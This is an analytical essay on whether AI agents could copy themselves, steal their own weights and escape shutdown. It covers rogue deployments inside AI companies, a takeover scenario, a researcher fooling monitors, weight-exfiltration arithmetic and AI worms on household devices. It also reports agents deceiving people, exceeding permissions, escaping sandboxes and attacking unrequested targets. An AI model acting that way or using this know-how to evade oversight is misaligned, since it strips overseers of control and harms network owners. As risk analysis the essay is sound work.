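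Harm of this kind also doesn't prevent people from shutting the AI down. If the criminal is using a commercial model, the developer can close the account. If the model is open-weight, the police have to find where it is running, which may be hard, but it is running on only one machine or a few.

Some criminals might want an agent that spreads, because hijacked computers cost them nothing and a network of independent copies has no central server for the police to seize. But it is hard to make money from an agent that no longer takes orders, and such an agent could draw attention to its maker's other activities. Someone who only wanted to cause disruption would mind these drawbacks less.

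The word "rogue" is harder to apply in the misuse argument, because a criminal's agent does what its operator wants, against the wishes of everyone else. Having an operator matters in practice because the police can arrest them and perhaps make them turn the agent off, though an arrest achieves little if the agent no longer needs its operator.

Some cases fall between an AI following instructions and an AI going rogue. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes an intrusion, investigated by the security firm Dragos, in which the attackers had "no prior objective" to reach the equipment that controlled physical operations. Claude, which they were using, picked out those systems itself and planned a way in. If this second-hand account is right, the agent went beyond its instructions but did not act against its operators. Most people would hesitate to call that rogue.

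The kind of threat also determines which safeguards can work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, treats malicious users separately from misaligned models, which cause harm without being asked to. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training a model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it, or limiting who gets access. These measures do little against a model that acts without a harmful request. OpenAI would instead need evidence that the model lacks the ability or the inclination to cause harm, or a system that would stop it. Once an open-weight model is running on a criminal's own computer, its developer can apply neither set of safeguards, apart from any training that survives in the weights.

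Watkins's ranking is a persuasive guide to what a company's security staff should deal with this year. It is less of an objection to Ladish, who was talking about whether people could undo a particular event, not how soon it would happen. The misuse argument supports him in one respect, since an agent released on purpose needs no motive of its own. A criminal could give an AI both objectives and access to tools and networks, which matter far more than whether it can copy itself, according to a 2025 study cited by Live Science.

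### An AI that stays where it is

The other argument is about the AI systems that companies use internally. An agent working for its own developer runs on data-centre chips that the developer pays for, and has permission to use at least some of the developer's systems. If it escaped, it would lose these advantages and depend on hijacked machines, which might be able to run only a smaller model and whose owners could remove it at any time. It might also lose the chance to influence how the company trains its next models. An AI seeking power, or only trying to avoid correction, could reasonably prefer to stay.

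METR examined this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published later in May 2026. Its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. They looked for conditions that would allow a "rogue deployment", which they defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could run entirely on a company's own computers.

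According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The limits came mainly from the agents' weaknesses. They could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which they would need to stay hidden from people looking for them.

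The evidence about motive is mixed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start an unauthorised deployment to get a task done without planning to keep it running afterwards.

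METR also tested the monitoring. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, which makes the result less alarming. METR judged that with access they would have caught the researcher almost at once, and the models it studied had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. This protection depends on the written reasoning, so it would weaken if models learned to do without it.

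Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, described in August how an internal rogue deployment could grow into a takeover. In Cotra's account, a group of agents first sets up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and interferes with the systems meant to detect it, a step agents might be capable of within six months. Unaware of this, the company keeps buying computers and training better models. The agents recruit those models, which hide the deployment more effectively. Meanwhile the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group in effect runs the company and controls how it develops future systems. By then governments and armed forces may depend on those systems too.

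For most of this story, people could shut the AI down but don't, at first because they don't know anything is wrong and later because too much depends on it. In Ladish's scenario, by contrast, people know about the AI and want to stop it, but can't because it is in too many places.

Cotra's account has its own weak points. The agents would have to stay hidden through several generations of models, in a company whose staff can inspect every machine, and METR found they were bad at stealth. The newer models would also have to side with the hidden group instead of reporting it. But companies plan to rely on AI for some of the work that would expose such a group. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expected models would soon drive most of its security work, including defending against other models.

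Not every AI would have a reason to stay in its developer's systems. One that expected the developer to retrain or retire it could lose its place there, and might prefer poor computers outside to none. An AI could also stay and send a copy elsewhere. The argument hardly applies to an open-weight model that an outsider has downloaded, since that copy has no access to the developer's systems.

### How companies' safety rules treat replication

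AI companies' rules have moved somewhat towards this view. OpenAI and Anthropic now give self-replication less priority and focus more on what models might do inside the company.

OpenAI used to include replication in a broader risk category called Model Autonomy. In the April 2025 version of its framework, it split this category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, for which OpenAI tests models before release and must have safeguards ready when they reach a set level of ability. Replication became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting such a level. OpenAI said the threat models for replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the closer scrutiny, and that it might make replication a Tracked Category later.

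Not everyone saw this as a demotion. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new framework, partly for placing more emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. Replication did become more visible, because it now had its own entry.

OpenAI's Research Category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, whether or not someone told it to. It excludes cases where the model relies on abilities that OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. An agent that spreads as Palisade's did would therefore fall largely under cybersecurity, where a high enough level of ability can delay a release. One danger OpenAI lists there is that a skilled hacking model able to work alone for long periods could get past the company's monitoring, which would undermine its efforts to manage every other risk.

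OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Copies of an AI that people could not remove would meet that definition only if they also caused harm on that scale. Ladish's warning does not say what the copies would do, which helps explain why OpenAI found the threat model immature. Yet one of OpenAI's tests for tracking a risk is whether its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and Ladish's central claim is that an escaped AI could not be recalled. Waiting for a detailed account of the harm makes less sense if replication would make many harms harder to stop.

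In 2024, Anthropic downgraded replication from a threshold for stricter safeguards to a checkpoint. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that replication, at the level it first had in mind, did not require the stricter safeguards. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would still do more testing and prepare safeguards faster.

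*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, also criticized the policy's shift from "containment", which included stopping a model from taking its own weights, to security against people who might steal them. The new policy therefore left out the first step of Ladish's argument as it applies to a company's own model.

Anthropic's attention had moved to sabotage. In May 2025 it noted that the dangers it associated with AI that could do AI research generally involved "autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. The 2026 policy has a threshold for misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about whether they are safe. This is close to the danger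 Cotra describes. In the policy, Anthropic also assumes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, whereas Ladish warns of harm that becomes irreversible because there are so many copies of the AI.

However, the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the 2026 rewrite applied to the whole system of thresholds and do not indicate how dangerous a self-copying model would be. The company said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

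Rules in California and the European Union have brought part of the subject back. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with them, and the document covers "loss of control", including the inability to shut a model down reliably. Its highest level describes a model that can evade monitoring, with gathering resources "against active countermeasures" as one example. This is close to what Ladish fears, though OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory and says they may change substantially.

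Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The rewrite followed the July incident and early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. Most of the changes OpenAI had already made were to how it isolates and monitors models during training and testing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. These measures would help against both dangers, since a model confined to its test environment cannot hide elsewhere in the company or escape from it.

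### Why copies outside would still matter

Ladish could accept much of this and still defend his warning. Turning an AI off is the last resort no matter how people first lose control of it. METR thought companies could still shut down a rogue deployment if they tried hard enough, because it would be running on machines they controlled. A copy running elsewhere would survive. The company could wipe its own systems and start again, but the surviving copy could try to break back in, as Ladish suggested a few thousand copies might. Arresting a criminal who uses an AI agent is likewise a good remedy only if the agent stops too.

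On this view, replication matters mainly because it would make each of the other dangers harder to reverse. It would matter most in the early part of Cotra's story, when the company would still shut the agents down if it found them. Later, copies outside the company would make less difference, because people would already depend too heavily on the AI to turn it off. Control could then be lost even if no such copies existed.

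The reply also depends on the outside copies being capable enough to matter. A copy that could not train itself would remain only as capable as it was when it left, while the company's models and the defences built with them improved. Within a year or two it might be more of a nuisance than a threat. That would change if agents still inside the company kept sending out newer weights, which would combine Cotra's scenario with Ladish's.

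The warning itself says only what would happen if a rogue AI appeared, so neither form of this argument refutes it. They do challenge the idea that escape should come first among the dangers. The disagreement between Ladish, the security specialists and those who expect control to be lost in other ways comes down to four questions:

1. Could an AI obtain its own weights? A company's model would have to do this before it could spread as Ladish describes. A criminal with an open-weight model already has them, and an AI that stays inside its developer can do without them.
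2. Could the copies find enough computers to run on? Ladish expects more and more machines to become usable. The specialists think a large model would be hard to move unnoticed, and an AI inside its developer would have better machines already.
3. Would an AI try to escape shutdown without being told to? Ladish expects this of future agents with long-term goals. Those who put misuse first think a person will supply the motive sooner, while Cotra's argument needs an AI that wants to avoid correction but not necessarily to leave.
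4. Could people find and stop it? The specialists think ordinary defences would catch most copies, and Ladish thinks that catching most would not be enough. In Cotra's scenario, people might not realise there was anything to look for.

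## Whether an AI could obtain its own weights, and how fast the ability is growing

Of the two abilities in Ladish's sentence, getting the weights out has less evidence behind it. A company's own model would need this ability to escape shutdown, because the company can shut it down unless a copy of the weights is running somewhere else. If Claude broke into a thousand servers without reaching its own weights, it could run commands on all of them, but the model choosing those commands would still be on servers that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic could turn it off.

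The Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's study could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. Reports that a model has "escaped" often do not mean that its weights got out. Air and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos found real flaws, exploited them and got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running tests, but transferred no weights. A sandbox normally holds the harness and its tools, while the model runs elsewhere. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also reached another company's computers, but OpenAI could still stop them as long as the model behind them ran only on its own servers.

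### How weights leave a company

Weights can get out because the model takes them, because a person steals them, or because the company publishes them.

To take its own weights, a model would have to find the machines that store them, gain permission to read the file, and send it to a computer with enough storage. An agent that an AI company uses for its own research starts much closer to this than a customer's agent, since it already works on some of the company's systems. Ladish doubted in May that frontier models could do this yet. According to the essay *personality self replicators*, taking the weights is hard because the files are very large and some AI companies have started to add safeguards against it.

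The size of the file protects an AI developer more than it protects the owner of an ordinary office network, because the developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If a model took up 1,000 GB and the limit were 1 GB a day, the transfer would take almost three years. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 would shorten that to just over eight months. But a developer has to copy its weights to many data centres to serve its customers, so it can't lock them in one place, and an AI with enough access might change the limit.

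A person could steal a model's weights even if the model had neither the skill nor the motive to take them itself. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. The leaker probably had permission to download them, but Meta could not recall the copies. The developer of a stronger model would be equally unable to recall a stolen copy, though at first the thief would control it, not the model itself.

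When a company publishes its weights, as Alibaba did with the Qwen models in Palisade's study, nobody has to take them.

A rogue AI might also manage without taking its own weights. Air and colleagues suggest that it might recreate them instead, for example by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The result would be a new and probably weaker model with some of the original's abilities. An agent could also copy only its harness and instructions and keep using a commercial model through stolen accounts. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists this among the threats that Anthropic's researchers described. Such an agent would spread easily because it has no large file to move. But unlike the rogue AI that Ladish describes, it would still depend on the company that runs the model, which could cut off all the copies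 at once if it could tell their accounts from those of ordinary customers.

### How far open models have closed the gap

Air and colleagues tested Claude partly to preview what open-weight models could do as they approached the same level. On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier and scored 81% in Palisade's study.

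Anyone can therefore now download a model that hacks about as well as the best one Palisade tested. Its developer can't recall it, and its safeguards offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working attacks on real software. People who run their own copy can also remove the refusals altogether. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, chief executive of the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, said that almost any removal method a person could find on Google had worked in his company's tests.

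GLM-5.2 would not necessarily score 81%. CAISI's cyber tests measured how well models find and exploit flaws, but Claude's difficulty in Palisade's experiment came after the hacking, in moving the files and getting the software to run. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target machine in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Those later steps are closer to software engineering, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its own software engineering test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language.

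Anthropic researchers have since supplied some of the missing evidence. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that succeeded, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. So its weaker software engineering did not stop it from joining the steps, at least when the steps were easy. The researchers had removed some of the security measures, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*.

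Hardware is a bigger difference. In Palisade's study, Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model that fits on two data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, so it never had to find hardware that could run a model as capable as itself. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on newer data-centre GPUs with much more memory, even though it used a version with the weights rounded to 8 bits, which takes up less memory. An agent based on GLM-5.2 would have to break into machines of that class to make full copies of itself, or else install a smaller model, as Opus 4.6 did.

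The four-month gap comes from one comparison, and CAISI's estimate of overall ability puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind the best American models. Either figure suggests that an open model will soon match whatever a closed model can do, which removes the need to steal the closed model's weights. Theft still matters for abilities that only the newest closed models have. On a test of attacks against the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, while Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38% and Mythos Preview 57%. Defenders could therefore use stronger models than the one an open-weight agent ran on. If an AI ever surpassed people at strategy, which Ladish's more severe scenario requires, the first to do so would probably be a closed model.

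### What the rise from 6% to 81% can show

Palisade's comparison of three Claude models is the main evidence for the speed implied by "rapidly approaching." All three attempted the same job on the same target. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Took full control of the target | Got the Qwen weights onto it | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
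| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

According to The Decoder, Palisade said the jump followed improvements in both hacking and coding. On this target, coding and system administration account for nearly all of the jump. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the server software, but in 20 of 26 cases the transferred model then did not respond. Opus 4.6 mostly solved that problem too.

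This is progress on a former obstacle, since a worm that carries a language model has to get the model running on unfamiliar machines. Other models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 132 combined runs, excluding refusals, while GPT-5.4 produced one in a third of its runs. Alibaba's Qwen model with 35 billion parameters succeeded in none of 25 runs, and the next version at the same size succeeded in four of 31. Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability, which rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Together, these results are strong evidence that the ability to set up copies is growing quickly.

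The target was so easy that even the oldest Claude model broke in every time, so the figures don't show how fast models are getting better at hacking. They also don't measure progress towards taking guarded weights, which no agent in the study attempted. With only 36 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 81% is wide, from about 65% to 90%.

Extending the trend in a straight line does not give a usable forecast either. From May 2025 to February 2026 the success rate rose by an average of about eight percentage points a month, and at that pace it would have passed 100% by the end of April. The rise was also uneven, at about 11 points in the first six months and 64 in the next three. A success rate on a fixed test usually follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the task is too hard, climbing steeply when the model's ability is close to what the task requires, and flattening near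 the top. A steep climb may therefore show only that the test's difficulty happened to match the ability of that year's models.

CAISI's method of comparing models makes the problem easier to see. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

In this formula, making a task harder by a given amount divides the odds of success by a fixed factor. The odds were 2 to 34 (about 0.06) for Opus 4 and 29 to 7 (about 4.1) for Opus 4.6, an increase of about 70-fold. If a better defended network cut the odds by a factor of 100, Opus 4.6 would succeed there about 4% of the time. Another 70-fold increase in the odds would raise that to about 74%.

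Nobody knows whether a real network is 100 or 10,000 times harder in this sense, and a single scale for ability is too simple for a job with so many different parts. But the example shows why both reactions to Palisade's number can be wrong. An AI that succeeds 81% of the time on an easy target could still almost always fail on a hard one, and AIs a year later could often succeed on that same hard target.

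A measure with no maximum score, such as the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone, is better suited to forecasting. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that this length doubles roughly every four months. The trend is at least relevant because stealing guarded weights would be a long task. But the agent would also face an opponent, and METR found agents much weaker at tasks of that kind.

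### The dated forecasts

Ladish gave no date, but several people have since put dates on related dangers. The dates fall between the end of 2026 and September 2027, but they refer to quite different events.

Zhou and Freeman made the most precise forecast. They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the steps of replication separately, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. They wrote that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-replicating models "may be possible soon after". Some coverage merged the two statements. TechRadar's summary gives the end of the year as the date by which AI worms will be feasible, which is earlier than Zhou and Freeman forecast.

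Their forecast starts from a measured level of ability and has an explicit condition, and anyone can check the first part within weeks. It also avoids the problem of guarded weights, since small open models are free to download. Its main weakness is the test. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the network was emulated and the "exploit" trivial. Passing the test would show that a small model can put the steps together, but the model might still fail against devices that are harder to break into.

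This forecast concerns a different task from the one Palisade tested, so Palisade's results don't necessarily make it out of date. In May, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in a third of its runs. But Palisade's agents received the address of a machine with a suitable GPU, and the Qwen agents could divide the job, with one breaking in and a second installing the copy. Zhou and Freeman were interested in cheap household devices, where a model has to cope with unfamiliar and much weaker hardware.

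Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a far more dramatic warning on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could catch up. In the sentence that drew most attention, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*).

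His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Perfil's *La carta de Amodei* (2026), which printed parts of the essay in Spanish, includes his inference that a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage.

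The incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes do such things, but weaker evidence about the date, because it was a single event and Amodei did not explain how the agents would get from one company's servers to the whole internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that the incident happened during a hacking test for which OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. Several security specialists told Sabin they found the forecast implausible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said the internet has so many different networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to imagine.

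Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argued that if a swarm runs on a commercial model, the company behind the model can watch the activity and cut it off. An open model removes that constraint, but somebody still has to provide the computing power. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company can cut off the swarm only as long as the swarm has not taken the model's weights, and Amodei's botnet could hardly be "persistent" unless it had taken them or switched to an open model.

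Other specialists thought an AI swarm could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said it would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have effects around the world. Thousands of copies that nobody could remove would be enough for Ladish's warning to come true, even without a takeover of the internet, so someone can reject Amodei's forecast and still accept Ladish's.

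In late August, also drawing on the Hugging Face incident, Cotra estimated that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of half a year earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers, and reasoned that another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to stay hidden. The trend is fragile because it rests on two points, the second of which was an extreme case. The forecast also concerns agents that stay inside the developer, though such agents would be well placed to take the weights.

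Canal told Engadget that Anthropic's date for small models was a little earlier than his own. He expected to be really worried by "something more like summer of next year", meaning 2027. He attributed the recent pace to AI companies' staff using their own tools for research. He also said Anthropic probably had people who knew more than he did, so his guess gives only limited independent support. Bailey expected self-replicating models to appear but gave no date, and called it a "completely open question" whether they would take the form Anthropic described.

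Anthropic has commercial reasons to publicize what AI can do, and Engadget suggested the research might be partly marketing, since the company filed to sell shares to the public soon afterwards. Canal thought AI companies were more likely worried about each other's recklessness. None of these forecasts gives a date by which a closed model could steal its own weights.

### The search for a real case

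TechRadar wrote in October that self-replicating AI was not yet a reality, and no confirmed case of a model setting up a working copy of itself outside a test seems to have come to light by early December 2026. The closest known events are three break-ins described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models reached the internet in connection with security tests and then got into the real systems of three organisations. Replication would also require a copy of some model's weights running on the machine that the agent had entered.

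The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that the danger has not yet arrived, but it would be stronger evidence if people were good at noticing such cases. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing the records of its own tests, and nobody keeps records like that for a small open-weight model on a neglected server.

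## Whether the copies could find enough computers to run on

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but each copy needs a computer that can run it. Many devices are poorly protected. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that a botnet named Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them Android TV boxes with no built-in security. Few such devices could run a capable model by themselves.

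Two groups of researchers studied ways around this in 2026. One, at Anthropic, split a model across cheap household devices. The other, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm whose copies on weak machines use the GPUs of stronger ones.

### What a copy needs

A model runs inside an inference server, a program that loads the weights into memory and uses them to answer requests. (Inference means running a trained model.) The harness sends text to the server, which returns the model's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

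A model's weights have to fit in memory. The TV boxes in Anthropic's experiments had 4 GB each, which is a lot for such a cheap device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Even with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters would take up all 4 GB, leaving no room for the box's own software. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, has 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, those parameters would fill the memory of 93 boxes.

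Processing power matters too, because the computer has to do a calculation with billions of weights for every token. A slow processor gets the same answer, but an agent may have to produce tens of thousands of tokens to set up software on an unfamiliar machine, so the delays add up.

Engineers can overcome the memory limit by splitting a model across several devices, which they call sharding. Each device stores some of the weights, does its part of the calculation and passes on the result. The devices have to exchange data for every token, so a slow connection delays each one. All the devices also have to be working at the same time. If each of 15 devices were available 95% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, the whole group would be available only 46% of the time.

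### Anthropic's tests on household devices

Zhou and Freeman, who expect small models to be nearly ready to replicate by the end of 2026, studied how far such models could get on this kind of hardware. They divided replication into four stages: scanning the network, getting into a device, setting up an inference server, and spreading further. They focused on whether a model could get an inference server running on a device it had never seen. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), they deliberately left out the break-in because earlier research had shown that small models could exploit flaws.

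A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters installed Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model of about the same size, on eight of nine types of hardware. The types included Apple computers, a gaming PC and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. The test did not cover whether Qwen could copy itself.

The researchers also let each copy leave notes for its successors about what had worked and what had failed. With these notes, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% by the fifth, even though its weights stayed the same, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Learning from earlier copies gives the model an advantage over an ordinary worm, which repeats the same mistakes unless its author sends an update.

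In a separate experiment, the researchers split a Google model with 26 billion parameters, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer, roughly a page of text, would take 21 minutes.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent could spread from machine to machine on its own. They set up eight emulated Android devices on Google's cloud, each with an open entry point that required no password. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but according to Tom's Hardware, they did not manage to do so usefully.

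GLM-5.2 was much too big for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread, because Llama could not continue it. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can direct the spread from outside, but not that a small one can spread by itself. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed this limit too.

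In these tests, the model that could do the whole job was too large to fit on the devices, and the smaller models that came closer to fitting could not do all of it.

### What two million TV boxes could do

Zhou and Freeman also estimated that a model running on the TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours to set up an inference server on a new device if it were the Qwen model, and 71 to 150 hours if it were Gemma. An ordinary worm can start running on a suitable machine within seconds.

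Tom's Hardware calculated that at the fastest of these speeds, infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of one agent's work. That is a fair measure of the total effort, but the spread would take much less time because new copies would share the work. If every new device ran its own agent, and each agent added another device every 28 hours, one device would become two million in 21 doublings, or less than 25 days.

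However, a single TV box cannot run an agent of this size. If a group of 15 boxes ran Gemma and took 71 hours to set up each new box, it would need 44 days to set up another group of 15. The group could go faster by writing a program for the first box and reusing it on others of the same type. Tom's Hardware suggests something similar, with conventional code doing the routine work and the model handling unexpected problems. An AI worm would then spread about as fast as an ordinary one on familiar devices and be slow only on new ones.

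Even a very large network of TV boxes would have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, each on 15 boxes, and would produce about as much text as 40 Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. This estimate is probably too high, because the 15 boxes in the experiment were on the same local network, and data takes longer to travel between homes.

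The largest Qwen model in Palisade's study needs two GPUs of that class, so 40 would be enough for 20 copies. Renting 40 would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues gave. To run quickly, an AI would do far better to break into 20 suitable servers than into the computers in two million homes.

An AI could still use the TV boxes in other ways, such as attacking websites, which only requires the devices to send traffic. In 2016, the Mirai botnet's attack on one company, Dyn, made Amazon, PayPal and Reddit unavailable to many users, according to Engadget. Criminals had built Mirai from internet-connected devices such as home routers and cameras. An AI could also survive on a large, slow network, since people would have to find it in hundreds of thousands of homes.

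### The missing break-in

Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor who called the exploit in Anthropic's test trivial, also had doubts about the company's claim that AI worms can adapt. He told Engadget that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, though people had to do some work for each new type of chip, at the least converting the program to run on it. He thought the prospect of AI doing that work was new, but he did not think Anthropic had demonstrated it "in a compelling way".

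The eight types of hardware are a partial answer, since nobody had prepared a version of the software for each one. For evidence that a model could break into the devices, Anthropic has to rely on other people's research. Palisade's smaller Qwen model, using one data-centre GPU, broke into its target and set up a working copy in a third of its runs. Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto released their worm on a network of 33 varied machines without giving it information about their vulnerabilities. It took full control of an average of 23 machines per run.

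The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers have not named the model, but Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes them as saying that anyone can download it. The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of its attempts and took full control in 44%. It then started a copy of itself on 88% of the machines it controlled. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

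Most of the failed break-ins were due to mistakes in the attack code. The worm usually chose a sensible approach but got a detail wrong, such as a quotation mark. These failures mattered little, because another copy could try a different attack on the same machine later. However, some machines withstood repeated attempts for the whole week.

Earlier researchers had largely dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the harness, which divided an attack into stages, kept a record of what had already failed, and gave the model reference material about known flaws when needed. A small model knows fewer technical facts than a large one, and they argue that this had held it back more than poor reasoning. If they are right, testers who use a simple harness will overestimate how large a model has to be to replicate.

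The harness also did much of the copying. The worm kept making errors when it tried to install its own software, so the researchers wrote tools that did most of the installation and left the model to handle whatever went wrong. The 88% therefore comes from an easier task than Anthropic's test on unfamiliar hardware.

### Borrowing a GPU

Only five of the 33 machines in the worm's network counted as GPU machines. Copies on the other 28 relied on those five for their reasoning, so even a device with almost no memory could take part. This is a more practical way around the memory shortage than splitting a model across 15 TV boxes, because the model runs at full speed and the weak devices hold only a small program.

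In their main experiments, Guan and colleagues supplied all the computing power from a shared pool of GPUs so that they could run several at once. When the worm took over a GPU machine, it gained another copy but no extra computing power. They acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with one GPU and had to find the rest. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

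GPUs were also much easier to find in the experiment than they would be on the internet. About one machine in seven had one, whereas Ladish's estimate of a few million suitable computers among billions implies roughly one in a thousand. Guan and colleagues say that millions of GPUs of the two classes they used have shipped over the past four years, which fits his estimate. But every machine in their network had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and they say the experiment did not test whether the worm could find scattered targets among well-protected machines.

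Anthropic tested unfamiliar hardware without a real break-in, while the worm broke into varied machines but had help setting up its software. Nobody has reported a single small model breaking into devices that could run it and setting up its software there without help.

### How fast the copies would have to multiply

Whether a population of copies survives depends on two rates. Let b be the average number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the proportion of copies that people remove per day. Over a short time the population N changes at the rate (b − d)N, so if both rates stay constant,

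N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t),

where N₀ is the number of copies at the start and t is the time in days. The population grows if b is greater than d and shrinks towards nothing if d is greater. Its doubling time is ln 2 / (b − d), or about 0.69 divided by the difference.

Zhou and Freeman expect an AI that spreads across household devices to have "a doubling time of days". If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become 10,000 in about 40 days. In Palisade's simulation, where the number doubles every 53 minutes, this takes about 12 hours.

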